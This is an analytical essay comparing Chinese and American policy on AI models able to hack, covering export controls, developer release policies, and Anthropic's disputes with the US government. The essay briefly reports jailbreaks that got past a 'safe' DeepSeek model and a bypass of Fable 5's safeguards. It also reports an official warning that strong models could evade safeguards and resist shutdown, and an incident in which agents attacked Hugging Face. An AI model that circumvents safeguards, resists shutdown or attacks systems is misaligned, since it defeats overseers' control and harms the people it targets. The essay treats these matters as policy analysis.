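In China, making a model "safe" includes keeping it from producing politically sensitive content. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) describes a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that Huawei and Zhejiang University built to meet official standards. It avoids such content, along with toxic speech and incitement to crime. It blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of malicious request, but only a little over 40 percent of jailbreaks, in which the user disguises a request as role-play or puts it in code.

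The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, has reportedly tested models with questions about sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. Companies must pass a government security review and register before they offer an AI service to the public, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

These rules apply mostly to online services inside China. Actualno (2026), a Bulgarian news site, reports that developers treated the open-weight models they put on international platforms as research tools and as a way to catch up with American rivals. This left a large gap, because a hacker can download a model and use it without going through the company's chatbot.

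This gap applied to Kimi K3, which came out in July. ChinaTalk contributor Aqib saw no close scrutiny of Kimi K3, or of GLM-5.2 a month earlier, and thought the government did not monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. Chinese regulators may have examined Kimi K3 privately. If so, they allowed the release of a model that, according to British and American testers, could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own.

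According to Actualno, SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released in recent years. It found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31 models.

The figure probably makes the companies look more careless than they were. They released about 95 models each, so many must have been small, specialized or outdated versions of little use to a serious attacker. SemiAnalysis also counted only published results, and a company may test a model without publishing anything. A count of flagship models alone, with American companies for comparison, would be more informative.

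### Z.ai's review, Chen Yixin's article and Framework 3.0

Z.ai was one of the first developers to change its approach. According to Ding and Anderson, it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August until it had done security reviews and warned organizations about flaws in their systems. This resembles Project Glasswing on a smaller scale. Z.ai had good reason to be careful, since by its own figures GLM-5.3 scored about the same as Mythos 5 on one hacking test. Patching a flaw everywhere can take months, so how much a warning helps depends on how long defenders have to act on it.

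On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risks in the CAC's journal. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) translates part of the article's title as "building a comprehensive AI security barrier." Chen put political security first among six risks, warning that hostile forces could use AI to fabricate rumors and incite confrontation. He put hacking second and named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" that endangered China's critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

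Martin points out that Chen did not discuss AI in China's own hacking operations. This is unsurprising, because Beijing routinely denies conducting any. The article is good evidence that the head of the ministry fears other people's use of such models, but it doesn't show whether his own officers use them carefully.

Chen also publicly criticized "closed-source ecosystems," even though ChinaTalk's contributors had expected the security services to be the main opponents of open models. The minister may have been aiming only at American companies, and he could argue in private for restricting open models.

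The next day, the CAC released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Actualno attributes to TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It focuses on agents and robots and treats loss of control as a core risk. Actualno reports that the framework contains the first official Chinese warning that the strongest models could get around their safeguards and resist being switched off. The framework was released two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

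The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. It could still gain force later, as an earlier and nominally voluntary TC260 document on generative AI did when the CAC in practice made it the standard for registration reviews. In November an official at China's main planning agency said new safety standards and ethical guidelines were on the way.

### The draft export ban

On October 16, the Commerce Ministry and the Science and Technology Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. The official announcement, which Xinhua republished, invited comments until November 15.

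The table shows how the draft would treat the technologies most relevant to hacking. It combines 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, with the Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters, which IT之家 reproduced.

| Technology or activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that generates and alters malicious code | Ban |
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Ban |
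| High-performance agents built mainly for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure | Ban |
| AI that helps find software flaws | License |
| Weights and other core technology of the largest or best models | License |
| Open-source release of AI technology | Automatic license |
| Foreigners' use of a restricted model through an app or API | Not covered |
| Technology that is already public | Not covered |

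A registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, companies must register before they sell any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them for use abroad or come under foreign control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no such requirement in earlier revisions of the list, and suggests that Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license. The bans and licenses were still a draft in mid-November, according to Ding and Anderson.

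The Commerce Ministry justified the AI controls mainly on safety grounds. It said that tools for generating malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defense and core government systems. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's concern that such tools could threaten China and the rest of humanity if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired them. The ministry also said it wanted to keep AI under human control and encourage open-source development.

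Outside analysts mostly attribute the restrictions to strategy and commerce. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors says the changes are "more than routine maintenance" because they target industries where China has a growing edge. In KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls them a response to Western restrictions. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hackers in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views hacking ability as a strategic asset.

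These explanations are compatible, and each fits different parts of the draft. According to ChinaTalk, the controls on large models and chip designs mainly protect intellectual property. The rule on foreign control would cover cases like Manus, an AI agent startup that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. That rule has little to do with dangerous capabilities, but the ban on malicious code does concern them and is hard to explain as a way to protect Chinese industry.

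### Which models need a license

According to ChinaTalk, a large model would need an export license if it met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some recognized measure, such as performance, use, safety or training efficiency.

The Straits Times reports a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data," a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. This condition would narrow the rule considerably.

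No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that level. But four models had passed the second: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models.

The two thresholds give such different results because Chinese developers favor mixture-of-experts models, in which only the active parameters add to the training operations. One of the Qwen models is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives

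6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is about a ninth of the first threshold, although the model exceeds the second by 20 percent. It would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach the first as well. ChinaTalk notes that a developer could stay just under 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten rule would be harder to avoid, and might already cover DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came sixth on LiveBench in September.

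Although the draft requires a license, the Commerce Ministry promises to grant one automatically for open-source releases and says these exports could essentially go ahead as soon as the company reports them. A developer could therefore still publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, unless officials decided that it counted as banned malicious-code technology.

The ministry's public explanation leaves unclear when a general-purpose model would fall under that ban. Officials could read the ban so broadly that hardly any strong programming model could remain open, or so narrowly that it would cover purpose-built hacking tools but not the models that power them. The question matters for models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot presents as a programming model but says is also good at building attacks. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 5, while the ministries were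 still collecting comments.

### Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba

Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm." Moonshot filtered hacking material out of part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but this removed only a small part of the model's gain in hacking ability. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, considers such filtering a good balance of cost and effectiveness but not a complete solution.

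Colville reports that Moonshot gave two reasons for its approach. It wanted to avoid pushing the frontier of hacking ability, and it wanted to give defenders a strong tool "rather than concentrating it in a few proprietary systems." The second reason is in tension with the first because it supports publishing a model that is good at hacking. It may also appeal to Chinese companies and agencies that had no part in Glasswing.

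Ding and Anderson present these releases as following the draft export ban. The releases did come after the draft, but Moonshot filtered the data during training and introduced the finished model in October, so it had almost certainly decided to filter before the ministries published their proposal. It may still have known the proposal was coming, since the Commerce Ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand.

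Alibaba went further and released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. Withholding weights protects against misuse better than filtering does. But Alibaba had kept some Qwen models closed before, and a closed model is easier to charge for, so the decision is weak evidence of a safety motive. The draft export rules would make withholding weights more attractive. Foreigners could pay to use a restricted model on Alibaba's servers without an export license, but installing it on a customer's servers abroad would require one.

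### When DeepSeek would withhold a model

DeepSeek has published the most detailed Chinese policy on when to keep a model closed. On the evening of December 3 it posted a 12-page summary on its website that restated its commitment to open weights but set conditions for its strongest models. The document was gone by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). DeepSeek has not publicly explained the removal and may only be revising the text, but the policy is hard to treat as a firm commitment until it reappears.

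DeepSeek tests for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These are the same four that the European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to assess, so access to the European market may be one of DeepSeek's motives. It tests every model it might publish without the filters on its online service, because the filters do not come with the weights. In each area, it then puts the model into one of three levels, which 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, explains:

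| Level | Ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, plus a documented safety margin |

Red-line analysis is a way to judge how close a model comes to a danger that its developer should never allow, given where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization. Actualno calls the policy a direct result of Framework 3.0, but the choice of red lines suggests that Concordia AI influenced it at least as much. DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia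 AI to assess one of its V4 Pro models, and the results came out on November 25.

The main weakness is that DeepSeek defines the levels by comparison with other models. Suppose it judged hacking ability by ExploitBench alone and accepted Moonshot's scores of 74.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A new DeepSeek model that scored 57 percent, as Mythos Preview did in CAISI's tests, would be at L1. DeepSeek could publish its weights after a routine assessment, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. A model that scored 85 percent would be at L2. DeepSeek would presumably use more than one test, but the same problem would arise with any of them.

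This approach is defensible because a weaker model gives hackers little new if they can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. But each release also raises the level of capability at which the next developer has to be careful, so several companies following the same policy could together publish ever more dangerous models. DeepSeek seems aware of this, because it promises to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. Since Chinese models usually trail the frontier by several months, DeepSeek would rarely have to apply L3.

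DeepSeek would also be judging itself, because its ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety and profit conflict.

Still, the policy would be an improvement if DeepSeek followed it. The company promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, summarizing the safety tests and explaining why it released the model. If other developers did the same, the 3.6 percent that SemiAnalysis found would rise quickly. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not announced the closure of any specific model. The first real test of the policy will come when DeepSeek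 decides to keep a model closed that it could profitably publish.

### Few of the limits are binding

| Measure | Status | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review and registration of public AI services | Binding | Control of content, including political content |
| Registration before export | Binding since October 16 | Information about exports and their risks |
| Export bans and licenses | Draft | Security and human control of AI |
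| Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Safety, including loss of control |
| Reviews and filtering by Z.ai, Tencent and Moonshot | Voluntary | Safety |
| Alibaba's withholding of Qwen weights | Voluntary | Unclear |
| DeepSeek's release policy | Voluntary, and off its website the next day | Safety |

Neither binding measure directly limits a published model's hacking ability. A developer could pass a content review, fill in the export form correctly, and then publish a model that can break into hospital computer systems. The limits that do address hacking are either voluntary for companies or in a draft that officials may still change.

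However, Chinese companies have reason to follow even informal guidance, since a developer that embarrassed the government could face a crackdown. Measures therefore affect companies more than one would expect from their legal status. This gap may be much smaller for a security service, which has less to fear from civilian regulators.

### Do the limits apply to the state?

The argument that states are less strict about dangerous capabilities is about what the Chinese state does with its own models. The measures since August are equally consistent with that argument and its opposite.

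The Commerce Ministry wants to keep malicious-code tools away from "non-state actors or malicious entities," but it doesn't object to the Chinese state having them. The draft also bans the export of agents built for defense and core government work, which implies that China expects to have such agents and use them at home. An intelligence officer in Beijing who uses a model on a local server to attack a ministry in Athens isn't exporting anything.

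The restrictions could even help Chinese hackers. If fewer foreigners can use AI to find software flaws, more of those flaws go unfixed. A license requirement would keep flaw-finding technology in China, where companies must already report flaws in their own products to the government within 48 hours.

The developers' limits would not hinder the state much either. DeepSeek's policy covers open weights and its own web and API services, so it would not apply to a private copy for a ministry. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support intelligence work, so Moonshot would find it hard to refuse a request for its unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

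Martin also mentions leaked technical documents, which Recorded Future News reported on earlier in 2026. They appear to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighboring countries, and possibly for training AI to support such attacks. If the documents are genuine, part of the Chinese state is preparing to attack its neighbors in the way the Commerce Ministry fears others might attack China.

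Civilian rules would probably not bind the army. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to organizations that use the technology without offering it to the public. Its laws on cybersecurity and data security leave the protection of military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, which does not have to publish its rules. The intelligence law requires officers to act lawfully and respect people's rights, but it doesn't mention AI. The army or the Ministry of State Security could have strict internal rules on testing AI agents and approving targets, or it could have almost none.

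The measures are some evidence that China is not giving up caution to catch up. Beijing has tightened its rules even though the lag behind American models has probably grown since the summer. But limits on release do little to slow a country in a race, since its developers can keep training as fast as before. DeepSeek says it will also assess models during training, but none of the measures since August requires a Chinese developer to pause training. By contrast, Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to work on safeguards.

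Framework 3.0 is the best sign that restraint might extend to the state. Rules against misuse protect the government from other people, but a model that resists being switched off also endangers the officer who runs it. If officials believe the framework's warning about such models, the security services have reason to test their AI agents carefully for their own safety. That reason is weaker for an agent that can only do damage abroad.

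### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

ChinaTalk's contributors imagined three ways in which China might handle its first Mythos-level model, the fictional GLM 6.

In the open release, Z.ai publishes GLM 6's weights as usual, and within days security researchers discover what the model can do. Beijing decides that it isn't dangerous enough to suppress but checks later models for hacking ability before release.

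Staged access works like Glasswing, but with the government in charge. Ministries and state companies such as State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, get the model first and look for flaws in their own systems. Other trusted companies get it two months later, and the public eventually gets a weakened version.

In the state monopoly, the CAC demands exclusive access to dangerous models for as long as it likes, and researchers working on the government's version of GLM 6 must hand in their passports.

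Four contributors gave odds in July. These are informal guesses, and the average is only a convenient summary of four people's opinions:

| Contributor | Open release | Staged access | State monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest thing to a real test so far. If its ExploitBench score is right, it is better at building attacks than Mythos Preview. Moonshot published the weights within weeks of introducing the model, and there is no public sign that ministries got it first. Apart from the filter, the release was open. What followed also fits ChinaTalk's story, in which the government tightens its rules only after a powerful model is already out.

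The government also continues to support open models. Schneider suspected that Xi's praise of openness in July was aimed mainly at foreign audiences, but the Commerce Ministry then included an automatic license for open-source releases in its draft. In November, Premier Li Qiang promoted open source at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where ministers from 20 countries agreed to cooperate on it.

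Other events make staged access more likely. Z.ai warned organizations about flaws before it published GLM-5.3, Alibaba kept its latest Qwen closed, and DeepSeek said it would consider releasing some models in stages. The quiet release of Kimi K3, one of Aqib's reasons for expecting an open release, is therefore weaker evidence now. But so far, companies rather than ministries have decided who gets a model and when. If this continues, the next very capable Chinese model will probably be released as either a weakened open version or a closed service, depending on which company builds it.

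The state monopoly scenario is the hardest to assess. In ChinaTalk's story, the CAC demands exclusive access to models in September. The real CAC released voluntary guidance that month, which is slight evidence against the scenario. But even if the government had a stronger model of its own, the public would see only ordinary releases and weakened versions.

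## How Washington treats limits on American models

China's draft export ban would restrict what foreigners can get without restricting Chinese agencies. Washington has acted in much the same way. In 2026 it cut foreigners off from two American models because it thought one model's safeguards were too weak. It also blacklisted the models' developer after the company refused to drop its limits on military use.

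### The export order of June 2026

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreigners from using either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Fable 5 was the public version and had stronger safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

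The government gave Anthropic no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had learned of a report by Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models in its cloud. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

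Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the Commerce Department relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the public record gives that concern some basis, but calls the order unprecedented. The department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had held that using software over the internet is not an export. It had also never used a rule about hostile intelligence services to deny access to all foreigners, including those from allied countries.

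Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws. It said the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it recalled models on such grounds across the industry. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

More than 100 security experts, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, also asked the government to withdraw the order. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes their letter as calling the Mythos models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized the letter. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, he compared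 the order with the grounding of a Boeing plane. Boeing knows why regulators have grounded the plane and what it must fix, he said, but Anthropic had to meet a standard that nobody had written down. He thought officials either had panicked about something they didn't fully understand or were punishing a company that was out of political favor.

The technical objection is strong for Fable 5. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them completed it, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, a Chinese model could give Chinese intelligence any capability in Amazon's report that the order withheld. The objection is weaker for Mythos 5, which could do far more than Amazon demonstrated, though only vetted organizations had access to it.

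The order lasted 18 days. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners, which let some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had in the meantime trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

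The quick reversal suggests that officials acted more from panic than from a wish to punish Anthropic, since they could have kept the order in place. But officials also gained influence over model releases. An executive order of June 2 had made government vetting of new models voluntary. Four weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Another American developer had meanwhile limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

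### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on military use, the opposite of the Commerce Department's complaint. Anthropic had a $200 million military contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

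On February 27, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label officials more often apply to companies from hostile countries. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in military work.

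Some defense officials say the dispute proved that the military can't count on Anthropic, which Anthropic denies. The worry is reasonable, because a commander doesn't want a supplier to decide in the middle of a war which operations its software will support. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for ordinary work. Anthropic says the government's real purpose was to punish it for its public criticism.

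The Pentagon had invoked two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27: blacklisting unlawful | September 25: blacklisting upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | Enforcing contract terms in good faith is not sabotage by an adversary | Training a model to refuse tasks "manipulates" it, whatever the motive |

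According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found in the California case that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic." The appeals court majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

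The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any developer, because all developers train their models to refuse some requests. Under this ruling, a safeguard can be the supply chain risk if the defense secretary also finds that removing the product is necessary and no milder measure would be enough. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

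Anthropic and the government have not settled. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

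### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had sent about six engineers to the agency to adapt the model, and the ban did not apply to this work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. One source told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. But TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* says it is unclear whether the agency had used the model in a live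 campaign or whether the engineers helped with any. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

More is known about a defensive test of Mythos. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on June 11 that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, as his source. But an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had found certain flaws within hours, and that finding them did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026). Intelligence agencies and Anthropic had been testing it on highly secure government systems as part of Project Glasswing. The official's account is more plausible because it is more specific, and a senator repeating a briefing could easily turn "found flaws in" into "broke into."

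None of these accounts describes which limits the NSA keeps when it uses Mythos against foreign networks. We don't know whether the NSA's version refuses anything, how long the agency tests its agents or who approves their targets. The Pentagon dispute doesn't help much in answering these questions because neither of Anthropic's two restrictions covers hacking foreign governments, which Amodei considers legitimate when the target is an autocracy.

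The agency does depend on outside companies in a way that a Chinese unit with downloaded weights does not. Stamos, who was partly guessing, believes that government agencies use Anthropic's models on Amazon's servers and that Amazon employees may review what the safety filters flag. The June order showed the dependence more clearly, because parts of the NSA also lost Mythos 5 when Anthropic switched off its new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

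### Courts, reporters and companies that can refuse

Anthropic was able to sue the Defense Department and win one of its two cases, which sets the United States apart from China and Russia. Chinese law bars courts from hearing lawsuits over acts of state in national defense. Russian law allows some challenges, but in 2018 Russia's Supreme Court sided with the FSB, the domestic security service, after the messaging service Telegram contested the agency's demand for the means to decrypt users' messages.

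American courts were not an especially effective check on the government, though. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the blacklisting while it considered the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude therefore passed around the start of September, weeks before the court ruled. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out, the government "only had to win once." The courts had even less effect on the export order. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, but Anthropic and the government negotiated an end to the order first.

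Reporters and members of Congress revealed that the NSA had Mythos, but they have found out much less about how the agency uses it. Still, a journalist in Beijing or Moscow who published a similar story about the Ministry of State Security or the GRU would risk prison.

Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company opposed, and Anthropic stayed in business and kept working with other agencies. But the Pentagon lost only one supplier, and by May it had signed major AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. An American company can decline to sell its model to the government, but it can't easily ignore a legal order. When the order came in June, Anthropic disagreed with it but complied the same day.

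Refusal has had harsher consequences in Russia. Pavel Durov, who founded the social network VKontakte, said he had refused to give the FSB data on the organizers of Ukrainian protest groups. He lost control of the company and left the country in 2014. In China, the industry ministry punished Alibaba just for being slow to report the Log4Shell flaw. Chinese developers may sometimes turn down requests from the security services in private, but no such case is publicly known, and the 2017 intelligence law gives them little legal basis to refuse.

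American companies' voluntary promises do little to limit the government. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding," according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its commitments concern how the companies run themselves and, even if enforceable, would not limit the Pentagon or the NSA.

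### Do all states behave this way?

The American record supports Leicht's argument that states in general want dangerous tools for themselves and limits for everyone else. Within four months, Washington tried to free its military from a developer's restrictions and to keep that developer's models away from foreigners. This is not necessarily hypocritical, since an official who thinks a model is dangerous in Chinese hands has a good reason to want it in American ones. The Pentagon also asked for all lawful uses of Claude, which left the law as a limit, although the government has wide discretion in interpreting the law in secret programs.

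A different view is that every state has this tendency, but it goes further where nobody can refuse. The Pentagon dispute supports this for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Because Anthropic could say no, the government had to make its demand openly and defend it in court. In China, a private request might have been enough. This is an inference from Chinese law and the lack of known refusals, since nobody has documented such a request to a Chinese AI developer.

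The evidence for the second view is much weaker for hacking abroad. Anthropic did not refuse the NSA, and reportedly sent engineers to help it. Judge Lin protected an American company's right to criticize its government, but that does not protect the owner of a network in Tehran from being hacked. No court, reporter or company is known to have changed how the NSA uses Mythos against foreign targets.

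The American checks may do more to prevent accidents than deliberate attacks. If an NSA officer's AI agent damages a foreign hospital, an engineer at the developer might notice, or a senator might mention it at a hearing. Chinese and Russian officers have less reason to worry about being exposed in this way. The NSA therefore has a stronger incentive than they do to test its agents carefully, but there is no public evidence that it does so.
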